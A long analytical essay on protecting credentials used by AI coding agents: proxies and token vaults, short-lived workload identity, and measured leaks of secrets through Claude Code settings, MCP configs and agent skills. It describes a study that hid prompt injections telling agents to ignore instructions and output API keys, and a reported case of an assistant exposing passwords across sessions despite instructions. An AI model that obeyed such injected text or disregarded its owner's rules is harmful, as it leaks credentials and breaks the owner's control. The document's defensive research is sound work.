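OAuth token vaults keep the long-lived refresh token and issue access tokens for one service at a time. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* argues that hiding secrets isn't enough. OpenClaw's skills (add-on packages) all share one set of keys, so a calendar skill can use the GitHub key even if the owner encrypts the key file or moves the keys to a secrets manager. Auth0's command-line tool connects each service separately, so the owner can revoke GitHub's access without breaking the calendar. It also sends Gmail tokens only to Google's addresses. Auth0 discloses that it sells the vault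 behind the tool. However, a malicious skill that can run the tool can use it to access any service the owner has connected.

| Variant | Where the secret sits | Can the agent's own process read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network proxy outside the sandbox | In the proxy | No |
| Tool server on another account or machine | In the server | No |
| Tool server on the agent's account | In the server, and often in its configuration file | Usually |
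| Reference resolved when a command starts | In the command's process | Yes, if the command prints it |
| Wrapper around the whole agent | In the agent's memory | Yes |
| Mounted `.env` file | In the password manager until a program opens the file | Yes, by opening it |
| OAuth token vault | Refresh token in the vault, access token in the program that makes the call | Depends on where that program runs |

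Only the first two rows meet the stricter rule that a coding agent needs. The others mostly prevent accidents, such as committing a file that contains a secret or leaving a token in a transcript. They are still worthwhile, because the release agent's token spread without anyone attacking the agent.

### Practical objections

Setup is the most common complaint about proxies. The owner has to run the proxy outside the agent's container, install its certificate and point programs at it with an environment variable. According to Anthropic, some programs ignore the variable, including the standard web request function in Node.js unless the owner turns on support. Infisical says the agent can also unset the variable, so the owner must block every other route to the internet. Infisical called the first version of Agent Vault experimental and a bit clunky. It has since added a single command that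 starts an agent behind the proxy, but the owner must still register the proxy and define what the agent may use.

A small tool server needs none of this, and a hosted service handles most of it. Speed isn't a problem either, since Jin and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.149 milliseconds for a web request and 0.208 milliseconds for a remote command, far less than a typical round trip to GitHub. But a broker, unlike a secrets file, can fail and hold up a release.

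A proxy that replaces placeholders with real keys works only for programs that send the key exactly as they received it. Anthropic warns that some programs check the key's format and reject the placeholder. Other programs use the key to compute a signature instead of sending it, as Amazon's cloud services require, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. NVIDIA's proxy solves the Amazon problem by signing the request again with the real key, but it doesn't handle connections that aren't web traffic, so it can't be used with many databases.

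Some programs exchange the key for a temporary session token, which arrives in the sandbox in plain text. Anthropic advises the owner to make the exchange outside the sandbox and store the token in the vault.

Owners can also set up a broker wrongly. When Kenney and colleagues connected one to a US economic data service, it put the key in the authorization header, but the service expected it in the web address. The request failed without exposing the key. The release agent would have a similar problem with NVIDIA's ready-made GitHub settings. They cover `github.com` and `api.github.com` but not the package registry's separate addresses, so the developer would have to write a custom profile for the publishing token.

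For remote logins over SSH, Jin and colleagues have the broker run the command itself. Letting the agent borrow the broker's login connection instead would give the agent a powerful channel that is hard to limit. However, existing workflows that rely on borrowed connections have to change.

Web pages that require a typed password seem to be the hardest case, because a person or program has to put the password on a page that the agent is reading. In 1Password's integration with Claude, Claude describes the site it needs, and the user approves the request in a 1Password window that shows the matching logins. Claude then stops reading the page while 1Password's browser extension fills in the password, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If the submission failed, the extension clears the password before Claude looks at the page again. 1Password fills in a login only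 on the website saved with that login.

This works, but it depends on Claude's software pausing. It also requires a person to approve each request, so it can't help the release agent at night. 1Password acknowledges that scripts on the page can read the password, as they can when a person types it, and that it can't control what the agent does after logging in.

The most serious objection is that a broker collects many secrets in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored with it and advised them to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues write that the incident shows the risk of concentrating secrets, though it doesn't show that the intruder took or used every one. Access inside a company can also be a problem. Anthropic warns that its vaults belong to a whole workspace, so an owner has to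 consider everyone who has an API key for that workspace.

Defenders of brokers reply that the secrets are already on many laptops, where nobody is watching them. With one store, the owner has one place to guard and one log to check. Replacing a key is also easier, since running sessions in Anthropic's service pick up the new one on their next call. This argument seems right for a firm with dozens of agents, but it is less convincing for one developer with two tokens, who would have to run an extra server to protect a file.

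Jin and colleagues call the broker a high-value target, and their design doesn't protect it from an attacker with full control of the machine. They suggest running the broker in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the operating system can't read.

Yu and colleagues go further and make the store useless on its own. In their protocol, the broker keeps secrets encrypted under a key that it can recover only with the user's authenticator, such as a phone or security key. The agent proposes one specific operation, and the user's approval gives the broker what it needs to decrypt the secret for that operation. The secret is still exposed in the broker's memory during use, unless the broker runs on protected hardware. Someone also has to approve each operation. The protocol lets another agent do this, but that agent would need its own authority, which somebody would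 have to protect.

A release agent that works unattended needs a broker that can use the tokens without asking anyone for approval. A thief who breaks into the broker can use the tokens just as if they had been stored in a file, for as long as GitHub accepts them.

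## The case for replacing stored secrets with short-lived credentials

A broker protects the developer's GitHub tokens without changing them, so a leaked token still works for anyone who has it. Some security engineers think the problem is using credentials that work this way, and that a locked file or a broker only hides them better.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) state this view most fully in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the IETF draft that would also forbid giving the model access to credentials. They call static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". A static key isn't cryptographically tied to its holder, so a service can't tell the owner from a thief. It also doesn't identify the caller, usually lasts a long time, and is hard to replace.

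These faults make one another worse. If a firm gives one key to three agents and the key leaks, the service's log won't show which agent leaked it. The owner also has to update all three agents at once to replace the key, which gives them a reason to delay.

Evidence that static keys lead to more incidents is thin. In a 2026 survey by the access control company Teleport, as summarized by NHI Management Group, 67% of organizations relied heavily on static credentials, and their reported incident rate was 20 percentage points higher. But Teleport sells an alternative, and organizations with many old keys may be careless in other ways too.

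Kasselman and colleagues propose treating an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running program. Large companies can already give their own programs credentials without storing a secret for each one. The platform running a program checks what the program is, issues it an identity that lasts about an hour, and replaces that identity before it expires. An IETF working group had adopted their draft by September 2026, but it is not yet a standard.

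### How a program gets an identity

The draft builds on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming programs. A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address. In `spiffe://firm.example/release-agent`, `firm.example` is the trust domain, here the firm, and `release-agent` names the program. An SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document) is a signed document that contains the ID.

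SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, the standard's reference software, issues these documents. SPIRE has a central server, which signs them, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it has no language model.) If the firm ran its release agent on one of Amazon's cloud machines, the process would go like this:

1. An administrator registers the release agent with the server, giving its SPIFFE ID and the properties a program must have to receive it. These might be the user account it runs under and the path of its program file.
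2. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on. It sends the server an identity document that Amazon issued to that machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon.
3. The server sends the helper the registrations that apply to this machine and signs an SVID for each.
4. The release agent asks the helper for its identity. It doesn't present a password or key.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the registrations.
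6. If they match, the helper gives the release agent its SVID and a private key.

Steps 2 and 5 are attestation, which means checking facts about a machine or program using a source other than the program itself. The release agent can't prove its identity just by stating it, because the helper gets facts about the agent from the operating system.

Renewal is automatic. Under SPIFFE, programs should keep the connection to the helper open so that it can send each new SVID as soon as it is available. According to Evertrust, which sells certificate software, SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default. Kasselman and colleagues propose repeating the checks at each renewal and suggest adding others, such as whether someone has modified the agent's software. An agent that fails doesn't get a new credential, and its old one soon expires, so nobody has to find and revoke it.

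The usual SVID is an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use to prove their identity. It contains the SPIFFE ID, a public key, an expiry date and the trust domain authority's signature. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* requires exactly one SPIFFE ID per certificate, because two would make it hard to decide whose permissions apply and whose name to log. The certificate also marks its key as not valid for signing other certificates, so the release agent can't create identities for anyone else.

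An SVID doesn't list permissions. Each service decides what `release-agent` may do, which means an administrator can narrow its access without replacing the credential.

SPIFFE also defines an SVID that is a short signed token, which names the service it is meant for and lasts five minutes by default. It is a bearer token, so anyone who intercepts it can use it until it expires. SPIFFE therefore recommends certificates wherever they will work.

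### What a thief would lack

A certificate contains a public key and can be shared openly, while the matching private key is kept secret. The holder signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, so the private key never has to be sent. A service that asks for a signature along with a token is checking proof of possession, meaning proof that the sender holds the private key.

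With mutual TLS, the caller proves that it holds a private key when a connection opens, by presenting a certificate and signing part of the opening exchange. On an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the website does this. The login server can put a fingerprint of the caller's certificate into an access token, and the service then accepts the token only on a connection opened with the matching private key.

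Mutual TLS fails when something between the caller and the service ends the encrypted connection and starts another, as many company gateways do. Infisical's proxy, one of the brokers in the previous section, works this way, so a release agent behind it would prove its identity to the proxy, not to GitHub.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) still works through such gateways because the proof travels with the request. Under IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the caller adds a small signed token to the header of each request. The signature covers the request's method and address, the time, and a fingerprint of the access token, but not the body. Kasselman and colleagues describe a related method that also signs a digest of the body, so that nobody along the way can change the release notes.

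GitHub's personal access tokens are bearer tokens, so neither mutual TLS nor DPoP protects the developer's two tokens today. If the package registry tied the publishing token to a private key held by the release agent, a thief who copied the token from a transcript could not use it without that key. Under mutual TLS, the thief would need the key to open the connection. Under DPoP, the thief would need it to sign a new proof for each request. The registry would reject an old proof copied along with the token, because it would name one address and a time that had passed.

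| What the thief has | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| A static key | Publish from anywhere until someone revokes the key |
| A short-lived bearer token | Publish from anywhere until the token expires |
| A token tied to a private key, without that key | Nothing |
| The token and the private key | Publish from anywhere until the token or certificate expires |
| Control of the running agent | Publish from the agent's machine, with new credentials, until someone notices |

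Google Cloud already protects agents this way. According to its *Agent Identity overview*, each agent on its hosting service gets its own SPIFFE ID and a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. The agent uses mutual TLS to reach Google's services, and adds DPoP when it goes through Google's gateway. A token used outside the agent's runtime environment fails with the error "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met", according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*.

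Google lets owners turn this protection off, for example so that agents can share a token, but strongly discourages it. Turning it off for sharing is awkward because tokens are most likely to be stolen when agents pass them to one another.

### What stays on the disk

Short-lived credentials reduce what an agent stores but don't eliminate it. For example, an agent still keeps a refresh token after a person approves its access through OAuth. DPoP can tie this token to a private key too, and the IETF notes that if nobody can extract the key, a stolen token is unusable by itself.

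OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a way to avoid refresh tokens. An agent's platform gives it a signed identity token, which OpenAI exchanges for a short-lived access token. When the access token is about to expire, the agent gets a new one by exchanging a valid identity token again.

The private key is harder to get rid of. SPIRE's helper gives it to the program unencrypted, because the program has to sign with it. A well-written program keeps the key in memory and never writes it to a file, and each new certificate comes with a new key, so an old copy soon becomes useless. But the release agent has a shell, so a prompt injection can have it run a command that requests an SVID from the helper, without needing to find the key. If the administrator registered the agent by its user account alone, every command the agent runs will pass the helper's check. Registering the path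 of the program file as well is stricter, although code running inside the agent's own program would still pass.

The oldest difficulty is supplying the first credential, which a program needs to prove itself before it has an identity. If that credential is a secret in a file, the owner still has a stored secret to protect. Cloud providers such as Amazon solve this by vouching for the machines they started. Where nothing can vouch for a machine, the SPIRE server can create a join token that expires as soon as the helper uses it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes an option to put this token in a file. A thief who finds the file after the token has been used gains nothing, but one who reads it before the helper starts could take the machine's place.

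In Anthropic's version, described in *Workload Identity Federation*, the platform also writes an identity token to a file on disk. The client software exchanges it for an access token that lasts between one minute and 24 hours, one hour by default. If an identity token carries a serial number, Anthropic normally accepts it only once, so the platform must write a new one before every renewal. An owner whose platform can't keep up may turn this check off, but a thief could then reuse any identity token from that platform until it expires.

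Firms that switch to short-lived credentials sometimes leave the old key in place. Anthropic's client software looks for `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` before it tries the exchange, so if the variable is still set, the agent keeps using the static key and everything appears to work. Anthropic therefore tells owners to remove the variable everywhere, check which credential is in use, and then delete the key.

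A trusted platform module, a security chip in many computers, can create a private key and sign with it without ever releasing it, so malware that copies the whole disk doesn't get the key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend using these chips where they are available but don't require them. SPIRE can use a key in the chip as the machine's proof in step 2, which removes the need for a join token. The chip doesn't protect the release agent's own SVID key, which is in the program's memory. An intruder who is still on the machine may also be able to get signatures from the chip.

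### Services that accept only static keys

The most practical objection is that a service may accept only API keys, in which case the agent has to use one. Surveys suggest that many agents are in this position, or at least that their owners act as if they were. Strata Identity, which sells login software, reports that in a survey with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents and 43% usernames and passwords. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, who runs the security company Token Security, reports that among the chatbots his company examined, 51% of actions on outside services used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. He blames convenience and speed, and says that most business users, who often build these chatbots, don't understand OAuth.

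*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey for the Cloud Security Alliance of 228 IT and security professionals about how they handle agents' credentials. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whose identity do your agents use? (more than one answer allowed) | A workload identity 52%, a shared account 43%, the agent's own identity 36%, a person's identity 31% |
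| How often do you replace their credentials? | Continuously or per use 20%, daily or weekly 17%, monthly or less 21%, rarely or never 9%, unsure 33% |
| How long does it take to set up and maintain login for one agent? | Under a day 17%, one to three days 23%, four to ten days 20%, more than ten days 7%, unsure 32% |

About half of these firms already treat some agents as workloads, but only a fifth replace credentials as often as this approach requires. This may be because pasting in a key takes only a minute (see the last row).

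Supporters of short-lived credentials reply that an agent can use its identity to get whatever credential a service does accept. Kasselman and colleagues allow it to exchange its main credential for a secondary one when an older system requires that. Google keeps outside services' API keys and passwords in a vault, and the agent shows its certificate to the vault to use them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points to a similar feature in HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secrets store that now accepts an SVID as a login. Logging in this way removes the session token that an agent would otherwise keep for its broker. But the vault still holds the long-lived key, so for these services the approach amounts to a broker with a more secure login.

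Fewer services now require static keys, at least among AI companies. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced in June that any customer could replace static keys for its models with short-lived tokens, and OpenAI offers the same for its own. This matters because nearly every agent needs a credential for the model it runs on. However, short-lived tokens can still grant broad access. By default, Anthropic's temporary tokens allow everything that an ordinary API key for the same workspace does.

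### Agents on a laptop

Attestation works well where a company runs the machines, but the release agent runs on a developer's own computer, where no cloud platform can confirm what is running. The developer could install a SPIRE server and helper, but would then have to maintain the server and vouch for the same laptop where the tokens were at risk.

A person can vouch for the agent by logging in. Anthropic offers a login command for people working at their own machines, so that they never handle a static key. This suits a coding assistant that someone is watching. However, it tends to leave a refresh token on the disk, and Netwrix found that the token Claude Code stores also works from another machine. Tying the token to a key in the laptop's security chip would prevent that, but the service has to support it.

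A job that runs at three in the morning is probably better moved off the developer's laptop. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, gives each job a signed identity token, which both Anthropic and OpenAI accept. GitHub also gives the job a temporary token that can publish packages and stops working when the job ends. The developer could then delete both stored tokens. There isn't yet an equally good solution for an agent that has to work on the developer's own files all day.

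### An identity says nothing about the next action

Otsuka and colleagues accept that workload identity works, and mention that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE together with OAuth in production. They object that it authenticates "the container and not the content". The helper in SPIRE can confirm which program is requesting a credential, but it has no information about the instructions in the model's context window. A release agent that has just read a malicious web page still has the same user account, program file and valid certificate as before.

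Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to tie an agent's identity to a fingerprint of the model and its software version, so that changing either would invalidate the identity. This would catch a swapped model but not a prompt injection, which leaves the model unchanged.

Anthropic warns that its token exchange is only as secure as the provider that signs the identity tokens. An owner can weaken it further with a loose rule about which tokens to accept. If the rule accepts a token from any repository in the firm, anyone who can run a job in the least guarded repository can get the release agent's access. OpenAI advises owners to match exact names for this reason.

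Kasselman and colleagues reply that authentication shouldn't be expected to do this. Each service still has to decide whether to allow the action, and their draft calls for logs that record which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. It also proposes that services warn one another when an agent starts to misbehave, so that the agent loses access before its token expires. All of this is easier when each agent has its own name. In Baron's survey, 68% of respondents couldn't very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, and the firm in the example has the same trouble with GitHub's records.

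If the release agent had its own identity, it would appear in the log under its own name, and the firm could revoke its access without locking out the developer. But if an injected instruction led it to publish a tampered release, every credential check would still pass, and the tampered version would stay in the registry after the certificate expired.

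## Whether rules keep a secrets file safe

As long as the developer publishes from a laptop, the release agent needs a stored token. The twelve rules proposed for its secrets file take little effort to follow, but it is hard to measure whether such rules work because outsiders can't examine files that stay private. Researchers have instead searched public code for files written by agents and their owners, and counted the secrets in them.

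### How an approved command becomes a public password

The largest counts concern `.claude/settings.local.json`, the file where Claude Code saves approved commands. Suppose the release agent wants to check a database before publishing, using a command that contains the database password. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the file might then look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
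    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=maple-harbor psql -h db.firm.example -c 'select 1')"
    ]
  }
}
```

The `npm test` rule is a pattern that allows any command starting with `npm test`. The database rule allows one exact command, so it stores the whole command, including the password `maple-harbor`. The security company Apiiro reproduced this with two of Anthropic's recent models and concluded that the cause is Claude Code, not the model, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*.

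The permission prompt is meant to be a safety check, but Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* points out that after enough interruptions, developers may stop reading each command before they approve it. Jim Christian's *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026) describes one result, 37 passwords and keys in plain text that Christian found among the approved commands while fixing an unrelated setting.

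Passwords in Claude Code's local settings file should stay private. Anthropic's *Settings reference* separates this file from the project's settings file, and when Claude Code creates the local file, it tells Git to ignore it. But it puts that instruction in the developer's personal ignore list, which applies to one machine, rather than in the project's own `.gitignore`, which is copied with the project. If the developer copies the folder to a new laptop, Git there has no instruction to skip the file, and the next command that adds the whole folder will add the password too. The personal list also doesn't help if someone has already committed the file, or if the folder becomes a Git project only after Claude Code creates the file.

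Other publishing tools don't have to follow Git's personal ignore list. Lakera explains that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, builds a package from the project folder, doesn't exclude `.claude/` by default and gives no warning when that folder is present.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, argued in reply to Apiiro that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand, since Claude Code sets Git to ignore the ones it creates. GitGuardian, which sells software that scans for secrets, disagrees. It reviewed about 3,000 appearances of leaked secrets and found every one in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). People therefore probably didn't write the files by hand. They may still have committed them, but in 539 of the 1,105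 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit with Claude as co-author had changed the file.

### How often the files contain secrets

From 1 to 3 November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. Of those copies, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one real secret. Together they held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. One was the owner password for a medical-records app's database. Apiiro didn't test whether the credentials worked, but one organization it warned confirmed that its key did.

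Apiiro's larger total, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, also covers older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved chat transcripts, so it gives a better idea of total exposure. Dividing it by 104,185 would give a meaningless rate, because that number counts only current copies of one file.

Lakera got a much higher rate from npm. It monitored the registry's feed of new and updated packages and opened about 46,500 of them. The settings file was in 428 packages, or 0.9%, and 33 of those files, or 7.7%, contained credentials. The 33 files came from 30 packages, so exposure was rare among all the packages opened, at about one in 1,550. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls these credentials live, but Lakera didn't, and its list includes passwords for local test accounts.

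A settings file on npm was therefore about seven times as likely to contain a credential as one on GitHub. Lakera's sample had only 428 files, but chance can't explain the gap, because sampling error would put its rate between 5% and 11%, still far above GitHub's 1.1%. Some of the gap probably comes from definitions, because Lakera counted test logins and Apiiro counted only secrets it judged to be real. People who publish packages also run publishing commands, which need tokens, and Lakera found npm tokens among the credentials.

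GitHub also blocks some common key formats when a developer uploads code, while npm publishes packages that contain them. This may be why tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm made up only 42 of Apiiro's 1,379 secrets. A package can also include the settings file even when Git ignored it correctly, so Lakera's sample contains ordinary working files. The settings file reaches GitHub only when the ignore list fails or someone overrides it, and a person who adds it on purpose may look through it first. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes.

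Looking through a configuration file for credentials may not help much. UpGuard, another security company, studied 18,470 public Claude configuration files to see what developers allow the agent to do, and described such files as containing no credentials. At the rate Apiiro found, about 200 of them would have contained credentials.

GitGuardian instead counted every secret people uploaded to GitHub in these files from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, whether or not it is still there. It found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects, about twelve times Apiiro's larger total. Of the credentials, 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them.

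The MCP configuration file is a more obvious place for a key. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes a study by Hush Security of about 82,000 public configuration files for the major coding agents. Hush found that 12% of credential slots, the places in a file where a login value goes, contained the credential itself. The others held a reference to an environment variable or secrets manager, a prompt, a placeholder or nothing. The rate is high partly because a credential slot exists to supply a login, while most approved commands have nothing to do with one. Hush used a value's name, length and randomness to guess whether it was a secret, and didn't test any of the values.

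GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. It also found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, including one that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

For instruction files, *The New .env*, by the security company Radware, has the most careful method of the group. Radware collected about 100,000 files of nine types from 45,000 repositories. A deliberately loose search for anything resembling a key flagged 24,441 files, and a language model sorted them into real secrets, weak ones such as test passwords, and false alarms. Radware's staff then checked a sample of 210 verdicts, found that about 88% of the "real" ones were correct, and reviewed every remaining finding by hand. They found about 100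 secrets for outside services and 300 weak ones, so roughly one file in a thousand contained a credential worth stealing.

Radware's summary describes the hundred secrets as live, but only 60% of the keys Radware could safely test worked. Its nine file types leave out `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, the instruction files that the release agent would use, so the rate for those two files is unknown.

Agents' add-on skills leak credentials more often than the other files do, but mostly while running. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* studied a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace in February 2026. Software flagged 3,156 as suspicious, the researchers ran those in a sandbox with fake credentials, and three reviewers judged the results. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked through carelessness and 83 were malicious.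 The rate to compare with the other files is 0.6%, because 107 skills had a credential written into them.

| File | Counted by | Sample | Contained secrets | Did the secrets work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved approvals on GitHub | Apiiro | 104,185 files | 1.1% of files | Not tested |
| Saved approvals on npm | Lakera | 428 files | 7.7% of files | Not reported |
| MCP configuration | Hush Security | About 82,000 files | 12% of credential slots | Not tested |
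| Instruction files | Radware | About 100,000 files | 0.4%, or 0.1% without weak ones | 60% of those it could test |
| Skills | *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* | 17,022 skills | 0.6% with a written-in credential | Not comparable |

Each rate is the chance that a public file contains a secret. The developer needs to know the chance that a file with secrets becomes public, which nobody can work out without knowing how many such files stay private.

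### How each control held up

**Instructions to the model.** Several of the release agent's rules work only if the model follows them, and in reported cases agents have ignored written instructions. In one case, involving the business network service NordLayer, the assistant exposed the same passwords in ten sessions. One case can't establish how often this happens, but correcting an agent in one session doesn't affect the next unless someone also changes a file that the agent loads.

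The skills study is closer to an experiment. The researchers ran each suspicious skill in Claude Code three times normally and three times with an attack hidden in material the skill would read, such as a web page telling the agent to ignore its instructions and output the API key. They classed 237 skills as vulnerable because they leaked in at least one attacked run but in no more than one normal run. This figure doesn't give a success rate for prompt injection, because the researchers had preselected the skills and counted a single leak as enough. They also used Claude Code's default settings, so a deny rule might have prevented some of the leaks.

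Most of the careless skills exposed sensitive data without an attacker or a disobedient model. In 352 of the 437, a script printed the data, usually because a developer had added the print command while testing and never removed it. One skill for Google's office programs put both the access token and the refresh token into the context window this way. The release agent's rules don't prevent this either, because telling the model never to print a token has no effect on a script that prints one. The developer would also have to check the release script's output.

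**Keeping files out of Git.** The release agent's file rules have Git ignore `.env` in every project. If the developer does that with a personal ignore list, the protection won't carry over to the next laptop, just as Claude Code's didn't. A line in each project's `.gitignore` is better, and GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends starting with one.

GitLab, a code host like GitHub, can also enforce the rule on its own servers by rejecting any upload that adds the settings file, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent or on anyone's laptop. But GitLab checks only added files, so it lets through changes to a copy that Git already tracks. A rule set for a whole group also doesn't apply to the group's existing projects, so an administrator has to add it to each one.

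Ignoring the file doesn't work for the project-level MCP configuration, because teams share it on purpose. Micha Rave, who runs Hush Security, says these files are meant to be committed but the secret never should be.

**Scanning for known formats.** Of the hardcoded secrets that Hush found, 55% had no format that would identify the service they were for. More than half of these were bearer tokens for companies' internal MCP servers. Across all public code, GitGuardian similarly could not trace 44.6% of the secrets it found in 2025 to a specific service. It had to find these from context, such as a random-looking string beside the word "password".

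Apiiro tested two popular scanners on its 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 (50%), TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%), and neither flagged 215 of them (19%). Apiiro says a password in a database command "is an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". The scanners probably miss a larger share than these figures suggest, because Apiiro could count only the secrets that its own method found.

The release agent's format check should do better with GitHub's tokens, which have a recognizable prefix, but it would miss `maple-harbor`.

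Git keeps every earlier version of a file, so a password removed from the current version is still readable in the history. Hush checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 configurations that had contained credentials. In 243 of them (3.2%), someone had removed a secret that was still in an older version. That percentage shows how often people tried to clean up this way, not how often the cleanup failed. The cleanup always fails unless someone rewrites the history, and even then other people may have copies.

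The skills study found that after developers removed credentials from their skills, the credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a project. Lakera warns that npm also keeps a published version of a package after its author marks it as outdated. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from Claude Code's settings in public images on Docker Hub, where developers share ready-to-run software. A single token for the web company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of one image.

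**Replacing the secret.** Rotation works, but people often don't do it. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian says teams leave keys alone for fear of breaking something, because one key tends to be in many build systems and programs.

Hush found that 80% of the credentials whose expiry policy it could determine didn't expire by default. This is a good argument for the 30-day limit on the release agent's tokens.

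Neither owner-only permissions nor Claude Code's deny rules stop malware that runs under the owner's account. When malware took an OpenClaw user's files in February 2026, storing secrets in one file would not have prevented that file's theft.

It would have reduced the number of places to steal from, and there are many. GitGuardian analyzed the secrets stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through npm packages and searched each machine for secrets during installation. On 6,943 machines it found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines were build servers, not laptops, so the figures describe developers' own computers less well than GitGuardian suggests. But the malware didn't search agents' memory folders, which may hold more.

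### Whether agents leak more than people

GitGuardian's best-known finding is that code written with Claude Code leaks secrets about twice as often as code overall. GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) from 2025. It reported a leak rate of 3.2% for commits with the line Claude Code normally adds to name itself as co-author, against 1.5% for all commits. Claude Code took part in 0.4% of the commits and 0.9% of the leaks.

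The monthly figures are less alarming. Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025, 2.4 times the rate for people working alone. By December it had dropped to 13 per 1,000, about the same as theirs.

These two sets of figures are inconsistent. The 3.2% for the year amounts to 32 per 1,000, and an average can't be higher than its highest month. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was 13, so the other months would have to average about 39 per 1,000 for the year to average 32. GitGuardian must have counted differently for the two series. Both show a higher rate for Claude Code during 2025, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the gap had closed by the end of the year.

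GitGuardian attributes the higher leak rate in Claude Code commits mostly to the amount of code. From April on, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as a human one, so there were more places for a secret to leak. Twice as many leaks in twice as much code is about the same rate per line. Commit sizes and leak rates both evened out by the end of the year, which fits this explanation.

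GitGuardian also writes that developers still control what they commit, and may ignore a warning or ask the agent to include a key. When it announced the report, GitGuardian (2026) added that tools like Claude Code attract people without formal training, who may know less about security. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* argues that developers now connect services and commit working prototypes before anyone has decided where the keys should go.

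Better models may also have helped. GitGuardian points out that the fall coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025. But it also reports that the rate peaked in July and August, so the decline seems to have started before the release.

This evidence doesn't separate the agent's effect from that of the person using it. Developers chose whether to use Claude Code, and those who did may have been more careless or working on projects that needed more keys. GitGuardian could identify Claude Code commits only if they kept the co-author line. The company also sells the scanning it recommends.

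To find out who put the secrets in instruction files, Radware looked up the commit that introduced each one. Only 10% to 16% of those commits showed signs of an AI author, depending on how strictly Radware judged them. Most of the others came from people who had pasted in a working key to get a tool running. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so these developers seem to have treated the instruction file as a private note to the assistant.

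The skills study found the opposite, with signs of AI assistance in the commit messages for 72% of the hardcoded credentials it found. The two samples differ, since people often have an agent write a skill but write instructions themselves. A commit message that mentions Claude or Copilot also doesn't prove that the agent chose to put the key there.

The developer and the release agent both have to follow the rules, but a deny rule or a written instruction is directed only at the agent. If the developer pastes a token into `AGENTS.md`, the agent's restrictions won't prevent it, and the pre-write check won't detect it unless it also scans what people save.

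### Whether better defaults would be enough

People who would let the agent keep a secrets file can accept all of these counts and still object to the conclusion, because the leaked files were settings, notes and configuration that nobody meant to protect, rather than secrets files covered by rules. Often the software or its documentation had led people to put secrets there. GitGuardian found that setup guides for popular MCP servers show the key written directly into the configuration file, sometimes the same file that teams commit, so a developer who follows the instructions exactly can leak the key.

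This objection is right that the counts include no files like the release agent's, which sits outside any project. If the rules work as intended, the counts will never include such files. Critics can't use counts of badly kept files to infer a failure rate for well-kept ones.

But people don't necessarily handle secrets more carefully in private files. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and thinks people take less care when they believe nobody is looking. These figures cover repositories of all kinds, not agents' files, and companies that pay for monitoring may not be typical. Even so, a secrets file on a laptop is about as private as a file can be, so its owner may also take less care.

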